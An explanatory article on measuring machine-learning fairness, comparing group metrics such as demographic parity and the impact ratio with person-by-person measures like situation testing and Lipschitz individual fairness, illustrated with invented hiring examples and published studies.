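# Assessing the fairness of machine-learning predictors person by person

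## What is being compared when one model is called fairer than another?

Researchers in algorithmic fairness, a field of machine learning, study whether automated predictions about people disadvantage some of them without good reason. The systems they study include those that screen job applicants, decide on loans and estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these researchers compare groups, checking whether a model accepts women as often as men, or makes more mistakes about black defendants than about white ones. A smaller number work person by person, examining which individuals fare badly under a given model and whether they would fare better under a different one. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

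Suppose a firm wants to screen applicants for a sales job. A predictor, or model, is a rule learned from past data. It takes in what the firm knows about an applicant, such as education and work history, and returns a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the applicant would do the job well. The firm picks a threshold, say 0.5, and interviews everyone who scores above it. Sex is a protected attribute here, meaning that the decision should not unjustly depend on it. Deleting sex from the inputs does not guarantee this, because other inputs, such as years of part-time work, can carry much of the same information.

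To check the model, the firm runs it on 100 men and 100 women it recruited in the past. It knows that 60 of the men and 50 of the women did well. Model 1 would have selected 54 of the men (48 who did well and 6 who did not) and 40 of the women (35 who did well and 5 who did not). These numbers are invented, but researchers calculate all the group metrics they report from counts like these.

### The group metrics

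Write $\hat{Y}=1$ for "the model selects this person", $Y=1$ for "this person did well", and $A$ for sex, with values $m$ and $w$.

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires equal selection rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=m) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=w)$$

Model 1 misses the condition by 54/100 − 40/100 = 0.14. The condition doesn't depend on how anyone performed, so a firm could meet it by selecting the required number of women, even if it chose the wrong ones.

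Equal opportunity applies the same test only to the people who did well:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=m) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=w)$$

Here the gap is 48/60 − 35/50 = 0.10. A capable man had an 80% chance of selection and a capable woman 70%.

Equalised odds adds a second requirement, that the people who did badly should also have equal chances of selection:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=m) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=w) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

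The extra gap is 6/40 − 5/50 = 0.05. A mistake of this kind favours the person concerned in hiring but works against them in criminal justice, where it lies behind the field's best-known case. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) recount in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, a risk tool used in US prisons was twice as likely to label black defendants high-risk as it was white defendants.

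Predictive parity reverses the condition and requires that the people a model selects do equally well in both groups. Model 1 very nearly satisfies it, with a difference of 48/54 − 35/40 ≈ 0.01.

The impact ratio uses the same selection rates as demographic parity, but divides them instead of subtracting:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group in question}}{\text{selection rate of the group with the highest rate}}$$

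For women under Model 1, the ratio is 0.40/0.54 = 0.74, which falls short of the four-fifths rule in US employment regulation. Under guidelines that date from 1978, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact and do not regard a ratio above 0.8 as such evidence (US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. The rule is a screening device for regulators, and its drafters did not offer it as a definition of fairness.

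The legal basis for the 0.8 cut-off is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rely on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal ban on job discrimination. The EEOC has moved to withdraw them and has sent its proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected final action in November, with the withdrawal taking effect in January 2027 and leaving unchanged how other agencies apply the guidelines. Employers would still have reason to compute the ratio, because liability for neutral-looking practices that hit one group harder will outlast the guidelines, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) noted in July. Researchers also use the cut-off well outside employment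 law.

### Ranking models two at a time

A second vendor offers the firm Model 2, which selects the same 54 men as Model 1 and 50 women, of whom 30 did well and 20 did not. The table compares the two models. Each gap is the men's rate minus the women's. The last row is the average odds difference, a popular summary that averages the two equalised-odds gaps and keeps their signs.

| Group metric | Model 1 | Model 2 | Fairer on this metric |
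|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in selection rates (demographic parity) | 0.14 | 0.04 | Model 2 |
| Impact ratio | 0.74 | 0.93 | Model 2 |
| Gap among those who did well (equal opportunity) | 0.10 | 0.20 | Model 1 |
| Gap among those who did badly | 0.05 | −0.25 | Model 1 |
| Gap in success among those selected (predictive parity) | 0.01 | 0.29 | Model 1 |
| Average odds difference | 0.075 | −0.025 | Model 2 |

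Model 2 comfortably passes the four-fifths rule because it is much worse at distinguishing capable women from other women. Its average odds difference is close to zero only because a large gap against capable women nearly cancels a larger one in favour of other women.

Calling one model fairer than another is a pairwise comparison, a standard way of reporting fairness results. *Fairness Evaluation with Item Response Theory* (Xu, Kandanaarachchi and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers use a metric to rank models by overall result or compare them in pairs to show that one method is fairer than another. The EEOC guidelines contain a legal version of this comparison. When two selection procedures serve an employer's purpose about equally well, the employer should use the one with the lesser adverse impact.

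Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes the routine in similar terms (pick a metric, compute one number on a test set, compare it with a fixed threshold) and objects that it leaves out the uncertainty in that number. In the hiring example, with a hundred men and a hundred women, the standard error on a gap in selection rates is about 0.07. Model 1's gap of 0.14 is only just distinguishable from zero, and Model 2's gap of 0.04 is not. The equal-opportunity figures are even less certain because they rest on 110 people. Ferrara proposes replacing thresholds with statistical tests that take account of group size. These tests would account for the uncertainty but would still compare averages.

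*A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) classified 95 software engineering studies. Fifty-six dealt with group fairness and 36 with individual fairness, including some that dealt with both, while two dealt with causal definitions. The imbalance is sharper in the choice of metric. The average odds difference and related metrics appeared in 26 studies, demographic parity in 25, equal opportunity in 24 and the impact ratio in 13. Studies of individual fairness used many different measures, none of which stood out. The search covered one database and required the word "software", so the figures describe only part of the literature. They also leave out benchmarking papers that compare many models with little analysis of fairness, where bare pairwise comparison is presumably most common.

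Das and colleagues examined 204 public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used at least one of 13 fairness libraries. About 70% were tutorials or explorations. Among the 60 that tackled a real problem, such as credit approval or patient retention, none used a metric for individuals, or for subgroups such as women of one ethnicity. Only 17% of the 60 applied a group metric directly. The other 83% used what Das and colleagues class as utility metrics, basic quantities like the number of false positives, from which a developer can build a group metric by hand. Saying that group metrics dominate practice therefore slightly overstates their use in this sample. A lack of tools is a poor explanation for the absence of individual and subgroup metrics, since the available libraries include one devoted to subgroups and others with measures that reflect unfairness between individuals. The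 sample excludes commercial systems with private code.

### The response matrix

The alternative tests several models built for the same task on one set of people and keeps the individual results instead of averaging them. The results go in a table called the response matrix, which has a row for each model and a column for each person. Each cell holds a per-person score, a number for how that model treated that person. Xu and colleagues imagine a public agency assembling a response matrix by having companies submit their models, perhaps without disclosing their training data, and running all of them on its own sample of people.

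Here is a small invented table for the hiring case, with a third model added. Each cell holds a situation test score, which is one minus the size of the change in a model's prediction when only the person's sex is switched. If a model predicts 0.62 for an applicant as a man and 0.47 as a woman, the situation test score is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dan | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
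| Model 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Model 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Model 3 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Column mean | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.83 | |

Each row is the profile of a model. Models 1 and 2 have the same mean, so comparing their means ranks them equally. But Model 2 depends moderately on everybody's sex, while Model 1 depends on it very little for three people and very strongly for Chloe. Each column is the profile of a person. Chloe fares badly under two of the three models but not under Model 2, so her low scores are avoidable. This is useful for the firm to know whichever model it was about to buy.

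The group metrics fit into the same frame. If the cells hold selection decisions instead of situation test scores, the difference between a row's average for men and its average for women is the shortfall from demographic parity. Group metrics summarize rows and have no counterpart for columns.

### Three different complaints

The meaning of a response matrix depends on what its cells record, and researchers have recorded quite different things. Before Xu and colleagues, people who analysed machine-learning models in this way recorded accuracy, for example the probability a classifier gave to the correct answer. Xu and colleagues introduced Fair-IRT, a method for estimating profiles from the matrix, and its novelty was to replace accuracy with a fairness score.

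An applicant scores 0.46, just under the firm's threshold, but would have done the job well. Switching her recorded sex, the protected attribute, leaves her score unchanged, so her treatment is perfect by the situation test. Rejecting her is still an error. If the firm retrained the same kind of model on a slightly different sample of past recruits, she might score 0.53 and get the interview. In that case, her rejection was also partly an accident of training.

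Dependence on a protected attribute, error, and instability across retrained models are separate complaints, and a person can have any one without the others. Each requires different evidence. An auditor can test for dependence by querying a trained model twice with different values of the attribute, without knowing anyone's true outcome. Measuring error requires the true outcome, which firms rarely learn for people they turn away. Measuring instability requires training the model many times, and the group metrics above don't capture it when a study computes them for a single trained model.

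Evidence about one of these complaints therefore does not apply to the others. The main Fair-IRT experiments measure dependence on sex. Work on predictive multiplicity, where similarly good models give the same person different predictions, measures instability. Work on systemic failure, where every available model fails the same person, mostly counts errors but sometimes counts unfavourable outcomes, whether or not they were mistaken.

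The case for profiles begins with a criticism of pairwise comparison. According to Xu and colleagues, most research reports such comparisons on one metric or another, and the resulting studies "often fail to reveal where and how predictive models falter", or what each model is particularly good and bad at. They argue that the field has produced ever more specific metrics without finding out how fairness is distributed over a collection of models or over the people those models assess. They make this claim to motivate a method and give no count to support "often". Part of it needs no evidence, since nobody can recover Chloe's 0.30 from a row mean of 0.75. The rest needs testing, because real models with similar averages might also treat most individuals similarly, and then the averages would lose little of importance. A profile is also an estimate, so it can be wrong about the person it singles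 out.

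## What do equal group metrics leave hidden?

Two models can have the same value on every group metric and still produce quite different decisions about individuals. In a hypothetical example, four women and four men apply for a job. Women 1 and 3 and men 1 and 2 deserve acceptance because they would do the job well.

Model A ignores sex and accepts everyone who passed an aptitude test, which means women 1 and 2 and men 1 and 2. Model B uses the same test but reverses the result for any woman who has taken a career break. All four women have taken one and none of the men has, so Model B accepts women 3 and 4 and men 1 and 2. It would make the opposite decision about each woman if she were a man. The rule is contrived, but a model trained on past data can learn an interaction between sex and another input without anyone intending it.

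| Applicant | Deserves acceptance | Model A | Model B | Model B with sex switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | Yes | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Woman 2 | No | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Woman 3 | Yes | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Woman 4 | No | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Man 1 | Yes | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Man 2 | Yes | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Man 3 | No | Reject | Reject | Reject |
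| Man 4 | No | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Each model is right about six of the eight applicants and accepts half the women and half the men. Each accepts one of the two women who deserve it and one of the two who don't, and classifies every man correctly. All the group metrics introduced earlier depend only on these counts, so the two models score the same on every metric.

Sex affects nobody's outcome under Model A, but it affects four women's outcomes under Model B. Women 1 and 2 lose a place because they are women, and women 3 and 4 gain one for the same reason, so the gains and losses cancel out in the women's acceptance rate.

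The situation test score shows the difference that the equal group metrics hide. If an acceptance counts as a prediction of 1 and a rejection as 0, Model A scores 1 for everybody, while Model B scores 0 for each woman and 1 for each man. Even the average scores differ, at 1 for Model A and 0.5 for Model B.

But an average of per-person scores can still hide who is affected, as Model 1's row mean hid Chloe. Suppose Model C makes the same decisions as Model A, predicting 0.75 for everyone it accepts and 0.25 for everyone it rejects. Switching an applicant's sex changes the prediction from 0.75 to 0.25 or the reverse, so all eight people have a situation test score of 0.5. Model C therefore ties with Model B on the average score, even though the switch changes everyone's prediction under Model C and only the four women's under Model B. With a threshold of 0.5, switching sex would reverse eight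 decisions under Model C and only four under Model B.

### Different people behind similar metrics

The example proves only that equal metrics can hide different treatment. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) examined how far this happens in models trained on real data. They started with a neural network trained purely for accuracy, then replaced it with models from several debiasing methods, tuned to similar levels of accuracy and group fairness. For each replacement, they listed the people whose decisions differed from the original network's. If the choice of method mattered little to individuals, these lists should have largely overlapped.

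The study used five datasets that are common in fairness research. The protected attribute is sex in Adult (US census records, predicting an income above $50,000), Dutch (census records, predicting a prestigious occupation) and Credit (predicting loan default). It is race in COMPAS (predicting reoffending by criminal defendants) and age in Bank (predicting whether a customer takes out a term deposit).

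Five methods aimed at demographic parity:

- Learning fair representations (LFR) re-encodes the data to obscure the protected attribute before training.
- Adversarial debiasing trains the model against a second network that tries to recover the attribute.
- Exponentiated gradient reduction (EGR) builds the fairness condition into training.
- Reject option classification (ROC) takes a finished model and flips decisions about which it was unsure.
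- Threshold optimisation gives each group its own threshold.

Krco and colleagues also tested versions of adversarial debiasing, EGR and threshold optimisation that aimed at equalised odds.

The overlap between the lists is the number of people on every list divided by the number on at least one. It was below 9% on all five datasets, and below 2% for the demographic parity methods on Credit.

This is a demanding measure, because a single method that changes few decisions limits the overlap for all of them. On Credit, ROC changed 0.42% of decisions on average and EGR changed 18.41%. Even if EGR had changed every decision that ROC changed, the overlap could hardly have passed 2%, so the low figure is weak evidence of disagreement. On Adult, the methods changed more similar numbers of decisions, so the overlap could have reached about 45%, and a result below 9% is much stronger evidence of disagreement.

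The models were also less evenly matched than intended. The table gives the figures for four of the demographic parity methods on Adult. Krco and colleagues ran each method ten times, and the last column counts only people whose decision changed in all ten runs.

| Model | Accuracy | Impact ratio | Decisions changed, average run | Decisions changed in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 84.5% | 0.36 | | |
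| LFR | 81.7% | 0.93 | 11.7% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 83.2% | 0.93 | 11.6% | 4.2% |
| ROC | 82.3% | 0.90 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| EGR | 77.0% | 0.91 | 18.9% | 0.06% |

LFR, adversarial debiasing and ROC are reasonably comparable. EGR is several points less accurate on this dataset and most of the others, so part of its disagreement with the rest may be due to its being a worse model.

The results from the ten runs are harder to dismiss because they compare a method with itself. ROC involves no randomness once the original network is fixed, so it affects the same people every time. LFR changed about 12% of decisions in a typical run, but only a fifth as many people were affected in all ten runs, and for EGR almost nobody was. The instability also depends on the fairness criterion. On COMPAS, EGR was nearly stable when it aimed at demographic parity (29.7% of decisions changed in every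 run, out of an average of 31.1%) and almost completely unstable when it aimed at equalised odds (0.07% out of 29.9%). Counting only people affected in all ten runs is strict, since it excludes someone affected in nine. Still, for many people, whether their decision changed depended partly on chance variation between runs, which is a form of predictive multiplicity.

Krco and colleagues turned these comparisons into a framework called FRAME (Fairness Arbitrariness and Multiplicity Evaluation). It has five dimensions: how many people a replacement model affects, in which direction, what happens to acceptance rates, who the affected people are, and which subgroups still get unequal treatment. They intend it to describe what debiasing did, and they don't offer correct answers.

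On numbers, the demographic parity methods changed between 14% and 31% of decisions on COMPAS. Methods that adjust a finished model generally changed fewer than methods that train a new one, as one would expect. (One entry has ROC changing 47.66% of decisions on Dutch. This is probably a slip, since the acceptance rates for the same dataset show men's rate falling by 35 points and women's staying put.)

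On the Adult dataset, every demographic parity method except EGR worked mainly by moving men from acceptance to rejection. More than a third of EGR's changes, and about 15% of LFR's, went against the aim by rejecting a woman or accepting a man. Krco and colleagues suggest that some of these may be side effects of keeping the model accurate.

The researchers looked for characteristics that separated the people affected by one method from those affected by another. The women in the Adult dataset affected by LFR differed from those affected by adversarial debiasing in marital status and education. The men affected by LFR differed from those affected by ROC in country of origin and capital gains. These differences were strong in a single run but did not persist when the researchers retrained the models, so they can't be used to describe the methods.

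The result most clearly relevant to policy came from the fifth dimension. Krco and colleagues split Adult into ten age bands and recomputed the impact ratio in each. Every method had brought the overall ratio to at least 0.9, but among people under about 26 it was consistently below 0.5, with ROC doing slightly better than the rest. They found this by applying a group metric to smaller groups, without using a per-person score.

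In an exploratory check, most methods tended to change the decisions about which the original network had been least confident, so the people affected were not a random sample. Krco and colleagues argue that choosing one such model over another without a reason still arbitrarily determines whose outcome changes, and that those people may fairly object. The evidence supports the claim that the choice matters to individuals. It can't settle whether any of them suffered an injustice, because a changed decision may be a corrected mistake, and FRAME's lists don't show which changes are corrections.

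### Equality by making people worse off

A small gap can also hide how debiasing changes acceptance rates, FRAME's third dimension. These are the rates on Adult before and after debiasing for demographic parity.

| Model | Men accepted | Women accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 27.9% | 8.8% |
| LFR | 17.4% | 17.9% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 14.5% | 14.1% |
| ROC | 9.3% | 8.8% |

All three methods nearly close the gap between the men's and women's rates. LFR doubles the women's rate, while ROC leaves it unchanged and cuts the men's by two thirds. A table that gave only the gap would not show this difference.

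*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses the term "levelling down" for making the better-off group worse off without helping the worse-off group, only to make two numbers equal. Its example is a cancer-screening model that misses more cancers among black patients than among white ones. The hospital can lower the threshold for flagging black patients, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. At some point the false alarms become unacceptable and a gap remains. The hospital can then close the gap only by no longer flagging some white patients, so that the model misses more of their cancers too.

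A condition such as equal opportunity fixes the difference between two groups' rates but not how high the rates are, and developers then choose the most accurate model that meets it. Changing a decision reduces accuracy least when the model is least sure of it, and both groups contain such decisions. Raising one group's rate while lowering the other's therefore reduces accuracy less than raising the lower rate to match the higher one.

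How often the worse-off group gains nothing depends on the kind of data. In studies of image and language models, some methods narrowed gaps by making results worse for the better-off group, or for everybody, without helping the worst-off. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tested eight debiasing methods on 44 tasks with tabular data, the kind typical of hiring and lending, and found something closer to a transfer from the advantaged group to the disadvantaged one. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose by a statistically large amount in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and the advantaged group's fell by a large amount in 31.3% to 62.5%. On this evidence, ROC's result on Adult is an extreme case. Chen and colleagues also applied a leading method to the disadvantaged group alone. This kept that group's gains without the matching losses to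 the advantaged group. Accuracy was similar, and the overall selection rate was only about 0.01 higher than under the usual approach.

Severe cases do occur with tabular data. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested debiasing methods on four prediction tasks built from US census surveys. Threshold optimisation for equalised odds lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both in the whole population and in the worst-served combination of race and sex. An attentive auditor would have caught most of this, because accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the unadjusted model's in only 1.7% of the cases where the method narrowed a race or sex gap.

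A regulator that checks only the gap between groups can miss a fall in the total number of people who benefit. Meta agreed in a legal settlement to even out the delivery of certain adverts, and *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) points out that the compliance metrics set no minimum number of people who must see them. In tests with real adverts, Meta's system reduced the disparities those metrics measure, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw adverts for opportunities.

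Levelling down is a good reason to distrust a gap reported on its own, but not to abandon group metrics, because group metrics can also reveal and discourage it. Mittelstadt and colleagues trace the problem to reporting only the difference between group rates, so publishing each group's rate exposes it. They also propose minimum rate constraints, which require every group to reach a set level, for instance of cancers detected, and so give developers no reason to lower any group's rate.

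### How much unfairness lies within groups?

Publishing both rates would not distinguish Model A from Model B, because their rates are identical. Both models' errors all fall on women, who as a group fare the same under either. In *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018) measure inequality within and between groups on one scale, using an index that economists apply to incomes.

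They give each person a benefit

$$b_i = \hat{y}_i - y_i + 1$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the decision and $y_i$ is what the person deserves, each 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. A correct decision is worth 1, an undeserved acceptance 2 and an undeserved rejection 0. The generalised entropy index then measures how unequally the benefits fall on $n$ people whose average benefit is $\mu$:

$$I = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\left(\frac{r_1^{\alpha} + r_2^{\alpha} + \dots + r_n^{\alpha}}{n} - 1\right)$$

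Here $r_i$ is person $i$'s benefit divided by the average, $b_i/\mu$. The constant $\alpha$ sets how heavily large benefits count, and Speicher and colleagues use $\alpha=2$ in their experiments. The index is zero when everyone benefits equally. Its great convenience is that it splits exactly into two parts. Write $w_g$ for group $g$'s share of all the people, $R_g$ for the group's average benefit divided by $\mu$, and $I_g$ for the index computed inside that group alone. Then

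$$I = \underbrace{\sum_{g} w_g R_g^{\alpha} I_g}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\left(\sum_{g} w_g R_g^{\alpha} - 1\right)}_{\text{between groups}}$$

The between-group part is what would remain if everybody received their own group's average.

Under Model A the four women's benefits are 1, 2, 0 and 1, and every man's is 1. The average is 1 in both groups, so the between-group part of the index is zero. The eight squared benefits average 10/8 = 1.25, so the index is (1.25 − 1)/2 = 0.125, all of it from inequality among the women. Neither the selection rates nor the overall accuracy revealed this inequality. Under Model B the women's benefits are 0, 1, 1 and 2, the same four numbers in a different order, so the index is again 0.125.

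The tie follows from one of the index's axioms, anonymity, which requires that the index depend only on the benefits and not on who receives them. Anonymity makes sense for measuring income inequality in a country, but it also means that the index can show unfairness within a group without identifying anyone who suffers it. Because benefits here record errors, a dependence on sex that leaves the pattern of errors unchanged does not affect the index.

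On real data the within-group part dominates. For logistic regression, a standard classifier, on COMPAS, Speicher and colleagues found that the overall index peaked near 0.6 as they varied the decision threshold, while the between-group part never exceeded about 0.01. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the peak comes when the model gives everybody the unfavourable decision. At the accuracy they report for normal use (66%), the index was 0.145. The index also squares differences, so a substantial gap between groups can produce a small between-group part. With two groups of equal size and an average benefit of 1, a between-group part of 0.01 corresponds to group averages of about 0.86 and 1.14. In one group, undeserved rejections then exceed undeserved acceptances by about 14% of its members, and in the other the reverse is true.

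A more robust finding is that reducing only the between-group part of the index can increase total unfairness. Speicher and colleagues proved that if minimising that part alone gives a different between-group value from minimising the whole index at the same level of accuracy, unfairness within groups must rise by enough to raise the total. They also applied a published method for equalising wrongful rejections between white and non-white defendants to the COMPAS data. As they tightened the constraint, unfairness among white defendants rose almost steadily, and total unfairness also rose over part of the range. They accept that closing group gaps may still be right, for legal reasons or to redress a particular prejudice.

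Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *Stairway to Fairness*, found a similar pattern in recommender systems. They had four language models recommend films, jobs and music, with and without information about the user's protected attributes, which made eight runs on each of three datasets. They scored each user's top ten recommendations from 0 to 1 by how well they matched what the user went on to choose. They then measured inequality in these scores with the Gini index, which is 0 when all users have the same score and approaches 1 when a few users have nearly all of the total. These are the results for GLM-4-9B, one of the stronger models, without information about protected attributes. The groups combine three attributes, such as sex, age and occupation.

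| Recommendations | Number of groups | Gini between groups | Gini between individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 12 | 0.130 | 0.705 |
| Music | 29 | 0.162 | 0.462 |
| Jobs | 36 | 0.828 | 0.956 |

Rampisela and colleagues found that inequality in this model's results was larger within groups than between them, and almost as large within groups as between individuals. This held for every way they grouped the users and for each of three indices.

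Much of this inequality follows arithmetically from the number of users who scored zero. In the film data, only 37.7% of users got at least one match in their top ten, so the other 62.3% scored zero. A Gini index can't be lower than the share of people with nothing, so these users account for most of the 0.705. Every sizeable group contains both lucky and unlucky users, and the group's average hides the differences between them. This individual inequality matters to the users, but nothing links it to a protected attribute, and some of it may come from tastes that are hard to predict.

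On all three of the study's datasets, the model that was fairest for groups by the Gini index was also fairest for individuals, so comparing groups was enough to identify it. This did not hold for the standard deviation, another common measure of spread, and no individual measure consistently reproduced a group measure's full ranking of the models.

### Averaging or pairing?

Xu and colleagues blame pairwise comparison for hiding where models perform poorly. Their complaint combines two practices, comparing models two at a time and comparing them by their averages, and the averaging is mostly responsible. Comparing just Models A and B applicant by applicant makes the affected women obvious. FRAME is also a pairwise comparison, since it compares each replacement with one original. Ranking twenty models by average situation test score would involve no pairing, but Models B and C would still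 tie.

Comparing a pair of models can't show whether an applicant who fares badly under both would do better under a third, as Chloe did. Checking this requires a response matrix with more rows.

Group metrics can still reveal patterns that individual tests miss. Models A and B both have an equal-opportunity gap of 0.5, because each accepts both deserving men but only one of the two deserving women. Model A has this gap despite perfect situation test scores. Woman 3's rejection could be a stray error or part of a pattern, and only a comparison of groups can show which. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider such metrics a useful warning when people use them for diagnosis, but object to using them to decide which model to deploy.

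Group metrics could have caught Model B if the auditor had also split the women by aptitude test result, because the model accepts every woman who failed the test and none who passed. Splitting groups more finely moves unfairness from the within-group part of the entropy index to the between-group part, until each person is a group of one and the within-group part disappears. But the auditor has to think of the right split, and the rates become noisier as the groups shrink. In this example, the subgroups that reveal the problem have two members each. A per-person score removes the need to guess the split, provided there is a defensible standard for what counts as unfair treatment of one person.

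## How can one measure whether a single person was treated unfairly?

To judge whether a model treated someone unfairly, an auditor must compare that person with another applicant, a set of past applicants, or an altered version of the same person. Researchers have proposed at least five measures, which differ mainly in how they choose this comparator and which of the person's characteristics it shares. The measures detect inconsistency between similar people or dependence on a protected attribute, but not errors.

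### Similar people, similar predictions

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, started from the principle that a model should treat similar people similarly. They assume a similarity measure $d(x,y)$, a number that gives how far apart two people are for the task at hand. The model $M$ gives each person a probability of each outcome, and $D$ measures the distance between two people's sets of probabilities. The requirement, known in mathematics as a Lipschitz condition, is

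$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y) \quad \text{for every pair of people } x \text{ and } y$$

When the only outcomes are acceptance and rejection, $D$ can be the difference between two people's chances of acceptance. If two applicants for the sales job are 0.05 apart and the model gives one of them a 62% chance of an interview, it must give the other a chance between 57% and 67%.

A firm that interviews everyone scoring above 0.5 will usually break this condition. Applicants who score 0.49 and 0.51 may be nearly identical, but their chances of an interview are 0% and 100%. Dwork and colleagues avoid the problem by selecting applicants at random with the stated probabilities. An employer might find this hard to explain to an applicant who isn't selected.

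Even a model that gives everybody the same chance meets the condition, so Dwork and colleagues look for the most useful model among those that meet it. They also prove that the condition guarantees similar acceptance rates for two groups only when the groups as a whole are close under the similarity measure $d$. If $d$ counts salary, and women earn less, a bank can meet the condition and still lend to far fewer women.

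Another drawback of the condition for a response matrix is that it applies to pairs of people. An auditor could score each person by their worst violation, but if the model accepts one of two near-identical applicants and rejects the other, both get the same bad score.

### Who decides what counts as similar?

Dwork and colleagues called access to the similarity measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. Several researchers have since tried to learn it from human judgments instead.

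Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, proposed consulting a human arbiter, whom the method assumes to be free of explicit bias. The arbiter has to answer comparisons without mistakes and put numbers on a few distances. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, removed both requirements. Their experts only answer questions of the form "is person $i$ more similar to person $j$ or to person $k$?", and they may get some of them wrong. The method assumes that the experts have in mind a weighted distance

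$$d(x_i,x_j) = \sqrt{(x_i-x_j)^{\top} K\,(x_i-x_j)}$$

where $x_i$ lists person $i$'s characteristics as numbers and the matrix $K$ holds the weights to learn. It also assumes that mistakes are more common when the two distances are close:

$$P(\text{the expert picks } k) = \frac{e^{d(x_i,x_k')^2}}{e^{d(x_i,x_k')^2}+e^{d(x_i,x_k)^2}} \quad \text{with } x_k' = x_j$$

If the squared distances to $j$ and $k$ are 2 and 1, the expert correctly picks $k$ about 73% of the time. The algorithm starts with a rough estimate of $K$ and adjusts it step by step to fit the answers better. Olson and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the estimate approaches the true weights as the number of people grows.

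In the experiments, a computer chose the "true" weights at random and generated the answers. Neural networks trained to be fair under the learned measure were almost equally fair under the true one, with differences of 0.14% to 0.60% across five datasets. But every network scored between 0.996 and 1.007 on a scale where 1 is about ideal, so there was little room for a difference to appear. The synthetic tests also used roughly 840,000 answers, about half of all possible comparisons among 120 people. The experiments support the claim that the algorithm can recover a shared standard of similarity if one exists, but they can't show that people have one.

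There is less evidence from real people. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, asked 20 Americans who reported having served on a jury to assess 200 defendants. On average, participants would have granted bail to 18.9% of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, but one would have granted it to 76.5% and another to none. The participants disagreed about when to grant bail, but they might still have agreed on which defendants resemble each other.

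Wang and colleagues also tried learning a similarity measure from the COMPAS tool's own risk scores. An unweighted distance got between 31% and 40% of comparisons wrong, depending on how they chose the comparisons, and the learned measure's error rate was one to five percentage points lower. They call this improvement large, but it is about the size of their reported error margins. Each participant answered 600 questions in about 71 minutes, so 840,000 answers would take about 1,700 hours. A measure learned from people will also pick up their prejudices, and these participants saw each defendant's demographic details.

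### From paired applicants to nearest neighbours

The situation test, a much older method, needs no general theory of similarity because researchers create a matched pair to compare. Xu and colleagues report that researchers in the United States have widely used it to study recruitment. Two research assistants, a man and a woman, apply for the same job with identical qualifications and experience. If the employer repeatedly favours the man, that is evidence of discrimination.

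Nobody can send a matched applicant to a decision made last year, so in 2011 Thanh and colleagues devised a version that searches existing records for matches. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, and Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in an expanded paper of the same name, describe how it works. Take a woman who complains about a decision. The method finds the $k$ women most similar to her (the control group) and the $k$ men most similar to her (the test group), leaving sex out of the calculation of similarity. It then subtracts one rejection rate from the other:

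$$\Delta p = p_c - p_t$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of the control group that the model rejected, and $p_t$ the share of the test group. A positive difference is a potential case of discrimination. It counts as statistically significant at the usual 5% level if

$$\Delta p - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_c(1-p_c)+p_t(1-p_t)}{k}} > 0$$

Suppose $k$ is 15 and the model rejected 12 of the women and 6 of the men. The rejection rates differ by 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40, and subtracting the margin of 0.27 leaves 0.13, so the case is significant.

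The method needs only a table of past decisions, so it works for human decision-makers as well as models. Using a set of neighbours rather than a single match guards against one odd decision. But the formula is unreliable with so few people. If the model rejected all 15 women and no men, the margin of error would shrink to zero, even though 30 people are too few to give certainty.

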